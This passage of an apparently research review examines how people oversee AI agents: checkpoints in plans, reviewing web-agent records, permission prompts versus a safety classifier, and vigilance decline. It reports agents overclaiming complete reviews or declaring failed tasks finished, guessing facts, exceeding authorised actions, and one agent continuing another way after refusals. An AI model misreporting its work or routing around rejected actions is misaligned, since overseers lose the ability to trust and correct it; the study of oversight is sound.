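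More importantly for finding errors, the formula assumes that a reviewer recognises every error at every check. In the survey, 81% of participants agreed that intermediate checks reduced errors, but this was their opinion, and Zhou and colleagues do not report a catch rate. In their earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 attempts. Three of these were in the cooking game, where people saw that something was wrong but expected the agent to fix it later.

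If reviewers can miss errors, an extra check could help or hurt. An error in step 2 may still be visible after steps 7 and 10, so checks there give the reviewer more chances to notice it. But if the reviewer wrongly confirms the work after step 4, the procedure treats the first four steps as correct, and a later search for the error would start at step 5, past the step where it occurred. Frequent checks also use up the reviewer's limited attention, which the formula represents only as time.

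The other large assumption is that the agent can always go back. In the database plan, redoing step 20 does not restore the old machine. A schedule that minimises time might skip the check before step 19 if the agent is reliable enough, even though the company could lose its customer records if there is a mistake at that step. Zhou and colleagues propose mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy, but leave them to future work. It seems sensible to set those checkpoints first and use the formula only to schedule the others.

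### Changing the wording or the structure of a plan

A reviewer who stops the agent and finds a flaw still has to repair the plan. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies such repairs with AMBIPOM, a tool that draws a plan as a graph. Each box is a step, and an arrow shows that one step uses the result of another. A person can describe a change in words and let a language model rewrite the plan, or edit the boxes and arrows directly.

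Thirteen people from an industrial research laboratory repaired plans that could contain errors, for questions such as how far apart two basketball players were born. On half of the questions, they had basic tools for commenting on the whole plan or editing the graph by hand. On the other half, they could also comment on a selected part, and merge or split steps with the language model's help.

Participants did no better with the advanced tools, reaching a correct answer on 63% of questions, compared with 71% with the basic tools. The difference was only four questions out of 52, so it is not good evidence that the advanced tools did harm. The advanced graph tools did reduce the mental effort of editing.

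Describing a change in words took less effort than editing the graph by hand, but the result matched what people wanted less closely. With the basic tools, they rated the match at 5.6 out of 7 for written comments and 6.4 for direct edits. One participant compared asking for a new version of the whole plan to "rolling a dice". Most people described large changes in words and then fixed the details by hand.

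Participants checked less carefully as the session went on. Early on, they often inspected intermediate results, but later they accepted answers that looked plausible. They also came to trust the assisted merging and splitting, rating it 5.5 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for language models' answers in general before the session. The two ratings were of different things, so the increase is only suggestive. Sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, and fatigue may explain much of the decline in checking.

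He, Kim and colleagues also tested how well a language model repairs a plan when somebody tells it what to change. They took 200 correct plans and damaged them in known ways to make 1,150 broken plans. For the mathematics problems, they ran the repaired plans to see whether the final answer was correct.

| Repair needed | Model rewrites the whole plan | Model sees and rewrites only the selected part | Model rewrites the selected part but sees the whole plan |
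|---|---|---|---|
| Change a step's description | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% |

Wording changes worked about equally well in all three conditions, but structural changes worked much better when the model could rewrite the whole plan. This is probably because a new step has to receive the right inputs and pass its result to the right place. Full rewrites had a small drawback, because the model sometimes changed steps it hadn't been asked to change. For reviewers, these results suggest correcting a badly worded step in place, but asking for a new plan when a step is missing, and then checking the whole new plan.

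These figures measure how well a model repairs a flaw that somebody has already found. He, Kim and colleagues also had three models write 200 plans each to see where flaws occur when nobody plants them. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans, GPT-4o-mini 28 and the newer GPT-5-mini 5. The faults were mostly in the connections between steps, for instance where one step required an input that no earlier step supplied under that name.

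A reviewer who approves steps one at a time could easily miss such faults, but a simple program can find many of them by comparing each step's outputs with the next step's inputs. He, Kim and colleagues recommend automatic warnings for mismatched inputs and disconnected steps. These warnings would not catch the forgotten tax program in the database plan, because it isn't in any of the steps.

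## Checking the record of a finished web task: three Microsoft studies

Most people in Zhou and colleagues' first study disliked checking an agent's work only at the end. But agents are often slow, and watching one uses up the time it should save. When Microsoft researchers gave a web agent to 12 people, eight wanted to do something else while it ran and check the work when they came back.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check the record of a web task that an agent has finished. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

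### A guessed ticket price

The agent was Magentic-UI, a research prototype that operates a web browser, runs code and edits files (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). It first shows a plan, which the user can edit and must accept. As it carries out the plan, it lists the steps in a column of text, with the actions under each step and the reasons for them. When the agent finishes a step, the interface hides that step's actions behind a summary. Next to the text, the user sees the live browser or earlier screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. Finally, the agent gives its answer and a short account of how it got there.

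In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket | 9 | 1 | An extra dish was missing |
| Save all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site | 10 | 5 | The agent did not scroll to all the recipes |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 | The agent guessed a price |

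The aquarium task involved a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, visiting four times in a year. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price, so it estimated one. The five-year-old needs a ticket for every visit, so guessing $5 too high overstates the saving by $20. Only three of the six participants who got a guessed price noticed the guess, and none of those three reached the correct answer.

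The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Two participants noticed this. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be looking at the right moment.

Reading the record did not always help. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The participant believed the log, which listed three items in the basket, but the browser showed only two.

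Others saw a problem and accepted it. One noticed that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough", which is a reasonable choice about how much accuracy the task needs. Another saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it", which looks more like a failure to act on a possible flaw.

Nine of the 12 found the text, screenshots or plans too long, repetitive or hard to follow. Mozannar and colleagues report that three quarters still agreed that the system was easy to use, but a usability score is a poor guide to how many errors users miss.

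### Three shorter versions of the record

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of the record:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases for the facts and actions behind it.
- The list had two parts. Requirements are conditions that the answer must meet, which somebody can write down before the agent starts. If the task is to find the price of a train ticket for Friday, one requirement is that the search covers Friday. Assumptions are choices that affected the answer but were hard to foresee, such as that a family buying museum passes will not bring guests.

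In all three, clicking on an item opened screenshots with the relevant part highlighted, and the full record was still available. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand. Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, looked at tasks the agent had finished and judged whether each answer was correct. They could also say they did not have enough information, which counted as correct for some tasks.

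| Design | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The comparison between designs is weak, though the order is suggestive. Each design had its own three tasks, of which only two had wrong answers, so the percentages in the first column represent 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. The flowchart and the list differ by six judgements, which one easier task could explain. The scoring also varied. "Not enough information" counted as correct for both wrong answers with the citation summary, but for only one with each of the other designs.

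Even if the list did help, it may have done so by making people work harder. Participants turned to the full record eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. With the list, they also spent longer checking than the roughly seven minutes they had expected to need to do the whole task by hand. Thinking aloud and writing down their reasons for the experiment took up part of that time. But the agent is of little use if checking an answer takes as long as finding it.

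On average, participants liked the list best and the original Magentic-UI display least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which would best help them check an answer, the original display came first.

### Why a sensible process reassured people

Half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable", and added that they might have done much the same.

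One task shows how a flowchart can mislead. The agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended and that had high ratings on the travel site TripAdvisor. It named two trails, only one of which was correct, and left out three others. A flowchart of this work shows the agent looking up hikes and reading their reviews, as a careful person would. The agent went wrong in carrying out those steps, so the same flowchart could describe a run that got the right answer.

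The process can still expose some errors. One participant noticed that the flowchart had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child. It is reasonable to judge work partly by its method, since an agent that skips something obvious is more likely to be wrong. But the more often wrong answers come with sensible-looking steps, the less those steps should reassure a reviewer.

Four participants also accepted wrong answers because the display showed supporting material, even though some participants had not opened all the screenshots. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took citations or a fluent style as a sign that a chatbot was accurate.

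Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude from the first two studies that a list of steps detailed enough to contain the error is too long for people to read properly, while a summary short enough to read may leave the error out. In terms of the four links between a flaw and a catch, more detail makes the flaw more likely to be visible but the reviewer less likely to examine it.

Most of the detail is irrelevant to the check, however. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through the records of 96 web tasks by hand for *HANSEL* and found that an agent took about 12 steps per task, of which only three were needed to verify the answer. The rest included scrolling, failed clicks and abandoned searches. One possible solution is to keep the full record and direct people to the steps they need.

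### A controlled comparison

The third study tested an interface of this kind, which kept Magentic-UI's full record and added the list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Reviewers could click on an item to see the evidence in a highlighted passage or screenshot.

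Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain record. In each set, two answers were right and two were wrong. This time, the same tasks appeared with both interfaces across the group. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per task. The agent's answers came from OpenAI's GPT-5.

| | Plain record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
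| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The counts can be calculated from the percentages and averages in the study. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms, because the catch rate was 54% with both interfaces, not much better than chance.

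Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compare the interfaces using an effect size called Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a slight correction for small samples. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster on average with the new interface. Individual times typically differed from the average by about 62 seconds, so *g* is about −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

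With only 12 participants, these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the time effect runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with anything from saving about 95 seconds to losing about 7. For accuracy, *g* is 0.18 and the interval runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which allows for a medium-sized loss or a large gain. Any effect on accuracy was too small to detect in a sample this size, so the study doesn't show that the interface has no effect.

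The largest effect was on confidence when people missed an error (*g* = 0.85), but its interval, from 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because this calculation treats the judgements as independent although each participant made several.

The effect on confidence, if it is real, matters more than it appears from the averages. With the plain record, people who accepted a wrong answer were much less confident than people who accepted a right one (3.6 against 5.1). That doubt could have led a reviewer to look again, or a company to send the doubtful cases to a second person. With the new interface the difference disappeared (4.8 against 4.7), so confidence no longer helped to distinguish good approvals from bad ones. *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of programming with agents, similarly found that confidence stayed about the same across tasks while how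 well people detected defects varied.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different tool, which picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place. Fourteen people used it to check answers and correct the wrong ones. They were faster than with a standard display, and their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. But they corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with the tool and 17 of 28 without it, which is not a significant difference.

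Better navigation did not lead to more catches in the Microsoft study, partly because participants often checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Participants who redid the task on the web could also have found the same errors with either interface, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out.

The kind of error probably mattered too. In one task the agent had to name the members of Apple's board who had not held top executive positions when they joined. It named one person, but there were three. In another it reported that no film with the actress Isabelle Adjani met the criteria, although one did. Highlighting the evidence for an incomplete answer doesn't show what the agent failed to find. One participant said of the agent's search, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

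### Choices that leave no step in the record

A list of assumptions can show choices that a list of steps leaves out. The aquarium's website shows resident prices only if the visitor ticks a box. Magentic-UI didn't tick it, and because the steps listed only actions, they didn't mention the box. For a children's museum that showed all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in Washington. A reviewer could have followed every step of both tasks without realising that the agent had made a choice. The line "assumes you are not a Washington resident" makes the choice visible, and the family can immediately tell whether it is right.

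This helps reviewers in a different way from highlighting evidence. Requirements help them check whether the agent did what the task demanded, while assumptions show them where the task left something open, which they often know more about than the agent does. Three participants in the third study disagreed with assumptions and would have changed them to suit their own purposes. In the database plan, an entry like "assumes that only three programs use the database" might have reminded someone that a fourth program used it too.

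However, somebody has to recognise an assumption before listing it. Two participants worried that a short list of assumptions meant the overview had left something out, and a reviewer can't easily tell whether a short list is complete. In these studies people wrote the lists, which is impractical for everyday use.

AI models are still limited at identifying which of an agent's choices a user should check. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the records of 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to one of the agent's choices. The models saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the choice that the user should check. The best score for matching the choice the user objected to was 0.52 out of 1. A list from one of these models would therefore miss many of the choices people care about, and the hand-written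 lists in the Microsoft studies may have worked better than automatic ones would.

### When the agent ticks its own requirements

In the Microsoft studies, the researchers put a green tick beside each requirement that was met according to the agent's own record, even when it had not been met. This was realistic, since a system that summarises its own work would make the same mistakes, but it meant that a wrong answer could appear with a row of green ticks.

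Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to false confidence. One participant complained that the interface "just seems like it's 100% confident". The experiment can't confirm this, because it tested the ticks together with the links, highlights and assumptions. A version with the same list but no ticks would test it.

Newer agents still give unreliable accounts of their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 recent models to review sets of files and report what they had covered. In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80% of those runs, it either reported a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely reported a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The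 researchers chose demanding tasks, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary work.

The same problem affects agents that operate a browser or a whole computer. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites that the researchers had altered to cause trouble. Four agents declared nearly every task finished, but between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. More capable agents aren't necessarily better at reporting failure. In *CURA* (2026), a weaker agent solved 113 of 361 tasks and reported failure 142 times, whereas a stronger one solved 290 and never reported failure. A reviewer of the stronger agent therefore has fewer errors to find, but gets no warning of them from the agent.

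A separate checker could fill in the ticks instead. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built one for web tasks. Their early versions invented requirements the user had never stated. When a model wrote the list of requirements and scored the work in one go, it also tended to choose ones that suited what the agent had done. The researchers therefore had the model write the list from the task alone. They added a separate search for unrequested actions, such as putting an extra item in a basket, because nobody can list in advance every way a task might go wrong.

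Rosset and colleagues also tested how the checker affected people. Reviewers first judged 106 finished tasks without seeing the checker's scores. After seeing them, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute this to failures the reviewers had missed at first. Some reviewers may instead have deferred to the checker, and it's impossible to tell which from a changed verdict. Still, the changes went in the opposite direction from the false confidence in the Microsoft interface, which makes sense if the scores come from something other than the agent's own account. This checker follows the screenshot when it disagrees with the agent's account, as in the pizza order, where the log listed three items and the browser showed two.

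## Whether people stop an unsafe action

If an unsafe action can't be undone, the reviewer has to reject it before the agent carries it out. The largest test of whether people do so comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code.

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the actions instead and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans in August 2026, and published its reasons and data in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

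### One dangerous command among ordinary requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also had the classifier judge the same commands.

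| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The sample is large enough that chance would typically shift the human catch rate for these testers and commands by no more than about two percentage points either way.

The testers also blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If either a tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone.

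About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Such a decline fits older research on people who watch for rare events. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how it chose when to show the command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

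The whole command was on the screen, so the flaw was visible. The testers must have failed to examine the command, recognise the danger or act on it, but the results don't show which. Some testers may have seen that the command was destructive and approved it because nothing in a test environment seemed worth protecting. Asking them afterwards what they had noticed would have helped to distinguish these cases.

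### How far to trust the comparison

Surveys suggest that people approve some actions without close review even when their own code is at risk, although they presumably read more carefully then. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about their use of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which is not significantly different.

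Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. Both groups may use agents more, but the difference between informed and uninformed developers remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used them.

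Developers report more care when asked about dangerous requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 77% of 107 respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so either people overestimate how careful they are or they are much more careful in their real work. Neither survey observed what people did.

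The classifier's 89% catch rate is harder to interpret than the human figure. A classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier or the testers in this study. It also doesn't publish the commands. If the researchers chose kinds of command that the classifier was designed to block, its catch rate would be higher than in ordinary use.

Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports both kinds of error for the March 2026 version of the classifier. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. These figures suggest that the classifier doesn't achieve its catch rate by blocking nearly everything, but they come from different actions and an older version.

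Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product, which gave it a reason to choose a favourable comparison. The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about the security of AI agents, still found the main conclusion convincing. In a comment on the announcement (Willison, 2026), he agreed that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't behave safely, but pointed out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands. Only an unusually slanted choice of commands could explain the whole difference between 13.6% and 89%, though a smaller bias could still make the classifier look better than it is.

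Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But people chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so manual sessions may have offered more opportunities for serious harm, however well people reviewed them.

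### Many rejected plans, few rejected actions

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. If they do, that would be a reason to ask people to review a plan once and let a classifier check the individual actions.

The rejection rates alone don't support this conclusion. Suppose a user objects to 3% of an agent's actions, and a plan describes 16 actions. If the objections are independent, the chance that the user objects to at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. A user who is no more critical of plans than of single actions could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures. Real plans vary in length and objections are not independent, but a plan gives a reviewer more to disagree with than a single command.

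Rejecting a plan can also mean something milder than rejecting a command. According to an April 2026 version of *Choose a permission mode*, a Claude Code user can approve a plan in one of three ways or pick "Keep planning", which sends their feedback to the agent for another round. A user who wants a different library or a smaller change would pick the same option as one who has found a dangerous step. If every version of a plan counts separately and users approve one in the end, a 39% rejection rate amounts to about two rounds of feedback for every three approved plans, which could be ordinary collaboration.

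A rejection doesn't show that the reviewer found the flaw. A reviewer may send back a plan because they dislike a file name, without noticing that the plan also deletes the only backup. The next version may then fix the name and still delete the backup. In the Delft experiment, people distrusted sound plans about as often as flawed ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often reviewers catch flawed plans.

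People also see plans and permission prompts in different circumstances. Anthropic estimates that users must answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, often in the middle of other work, and most are probably for safe, routine commands. Plans come up less often and usually at the start of a task, when the user is already thinking about what they want. People may pay more attention to a plan because it is a plan, because they see plans less often, or because it comes at a better moment.

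The 97% also excludes actions for which people have turned off prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. So people actively consider an even smaller share of the agent's actions than the number of prompts suggests.

On March 25, 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate at 93%. By August, rejections had fallen from 7% to 3% of prompts. The users, the agent or the mix of prompts may have changed, so the drop doesn't show that people became less careful. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it can also come from fatigue or a deadline.

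### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether people review plans better than single actions, researchers would need to plant the same flaw in both. For example, the flaw could be deleting a folder that holds the only copy of some files. Half of the participants would see the deletion as a step in a plan, and the other half would see it in a permission prompt just before it happened. Within each half, some would have already reviewed only a few items and others more than 50. This would separate the effect of the plan format from the effect of frequent interruptions.

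Participants should work on copies of their own projects. When they reject something, they should say what is wrong with it, so that a complaint about a file name doesn't count as a catch. The researchers would also need to include sound plans and prompts to measure false alarms. If the catch rate were 14% for prompts and 30% for plans, about 100 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Adding a second flaw that spans two steps, like the backup and its key, would test whether plans help most with problems that no single prompt reveals.

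Yan (2026) used a similar design to study permissions in everyday tasks in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

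People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. That block rate is far higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, probably because of how this test was set up. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, plain sentences described what each would do, and the session ended after 18 prompts. Participants had also just answered questions about which kinds of action they would allow. People can evidently judge individual actions fairly well when problems are common and the descriptions are easy to understand.

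Some of the approvals may also have been reasonable. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few would mind. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This group blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions, or 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan found that people reported high control in every group, including this one. This group's results show that involving people earlier doesn't necessarily make them stricter, but they leave the question about plans open, because a general rule doesn't describe what the agent will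 do.

### Advice for high-stakes work

Despite its results, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. In March it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such systems. Anthropic also said the classifier was arguably a step backward for someone who carefully checks every action.

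This advice can be reconciled with a human catch rate of 13.6%, because the testers answered a stream of mostly routine prompts, whereas a person who reviews only a few serious changes can spend several minutes on each. Users also know what they have agreed to, while the classifier has to infer it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user is well placed to know that "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, did not include overwriting its history.

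For the database move, this would mean leaving the routine copying to the classifier and having a person check step 19, where the agent starts to wipe the old machine. Anthropic's study doesn't test that arrangement. Yan's experiment comes closer. In a third group, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to participants, including all 7 unrequested ones. Participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than people who had to answer all 18 prompts. But both groups had so few prompts that there was little fatigue for the model to relieve.

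Rejecting an action also may not stop the harm. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Agents are supposed to try another approach when someone blocks the first, so reviewers need a way to reject the aim as well as the command.

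### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

A permission prompt shows the reviewer the action in question, but on a web page the problem may be somewhere the reviewer isn't looking. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this with 16 mock websites for shopping, social media and video. Each contained one manipulative design, often called a dark pattern, such as a box already ticked to share the visitor's data.

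Twenty-two people did eight of the tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, a web agent from OpenAI, doing the other eight. A text description beside each recording explained what the agent was doing. Participants could pause the recording or skip the rest if they disagreed with the agent. Letting the recording play counted as approval. The researchers didn't tell participants the study was about manipulation.

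| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when watching the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Average of the other eleven | 90% | 98% |

Tang and colleagues report that when people watched the agent, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks. But in the paper's own figures, people fell for it less often in ten tasks, equally often in four and more often in two. Both of the worse results could be due to one or two people, since each percentage is based on only about ten people.

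Much of the improvement probably came from the agent. Without supervision, Operator had avoided the manipulation in eleven of the same tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five, which are the first five rows of the table. On the eleven, a person could do well just by letting the recording play. On the five where the agent had left the decision to the user, people's judgement mattered most, and they avoided the manipulation only 54% of the time on average, though that was better than the 33% they managed alone.

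Participants nearly always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, for instance before placing an order, so inattention can't easily explain all of these failures. They seem to have looked at the action and not recognised the problem, which more frequent checkpoints would not fix. The recordings may have made the results somewhat worse, because they kept playing unless someone intervened, whereas the real agent would have waited for an answer.

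Some people avoided a manipulation without ever noticing it. They often stopped the run because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This is a sensible precaution, but every website in the experiment contained a manipulation, so someone who stopped every run at the first oddity would have scored well on most tasks. The experiment can't show how many harmless runs they would have stopped in ordinary use.

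People also noticed less when they watched the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight participants said they switched between the text and the web page and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which distracted them from the page.

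Participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms or search through settings, but they felt they had lost control when it chose between several reasonable products without asking. One suggested that the agent present its top three choices and let the user decide. For this kind of task, the reviewer would then see the alternatives before the agent's choice had narrowed their attention.

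## Why attention falls when almost every step is sound

Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied people who watch for rare problems, first in radar and later in airport security and hospitals. Their research suggests three reasons a reviewer might approve a flawed step: attention declines with time, people miss more of what they seldom find, and they defer to a machine that is usually right. All three could help explain why Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, but each needs a different remedy.

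### Decline over time

In 1943, the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simple imitation of their work, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). Participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step per second, and reported the occasional jump of two steps. Roughly one movement in 100 was a jump according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (12 in 20 minutes), or one in 150 according to Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* (about 12 per half-hour).

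Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. People who took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour recovered fully, Shalev writes. A telephone message encouraging people to try harder also sharply improved performance.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a signal from a non-signal, from their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they report a signal. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, describes two of the first studies to use the theory, both from 1963. One found that the criterion became stricter, and the other found that sensitivity fell. The review adds that people may stop looking for a while, which can resemble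 a mixture of the two. Recent studies cited by Hemmerich and colleagues mostly point to a stricter criterion and lapses of attention. If that holds for people who check an agent's steps, they can still recognise a flaw, but they approve steps without reading them or become more reluctant to object.

The clock test may exaggerate the effect for this kind of work, though. Mackworth's signal lasted only a moment, whereas a permission prompt stays on the screen until somebody answers it. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that the decline was nearly complete after about 35 minutes, and that it was small when the signal was stationary. Teichner attributed the larger declines with moving signals partly to tired eyes. A report from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, cites a critic who never found this pattern of decline in realistic simulations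 of radar search.

Time on task also does little harm when there are many targets to find. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people monitored a display in blocks of just under two minutes. Their miss rate fell from 29% to about 17% over successive blocks when each block had 16 targets, but rose from 40% to 76% when each had only two. The figures for individual two-target blocks are imprecise, but the overall trends clearly went in opposite directions.

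### Misses when flaws are rare

Reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, even if they are fresh and have unlimited time. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task, in which people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Some of these misses may be accidental button presses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who nearly always give the same answer can develop a habit of pressing that button too quickly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes two further explanations: when targets are rare, people give up searching sooner, and they need stronger evidence before they call something a target. A reviewer might stop reading a long command before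 its dangerous last part, or read all of it and decide that it is probably fine.

The effect also occurs among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Harder images can't explain the difference, because the cases were identical. The setting may explain part of it, since nobody had to call a patient back after the research session.

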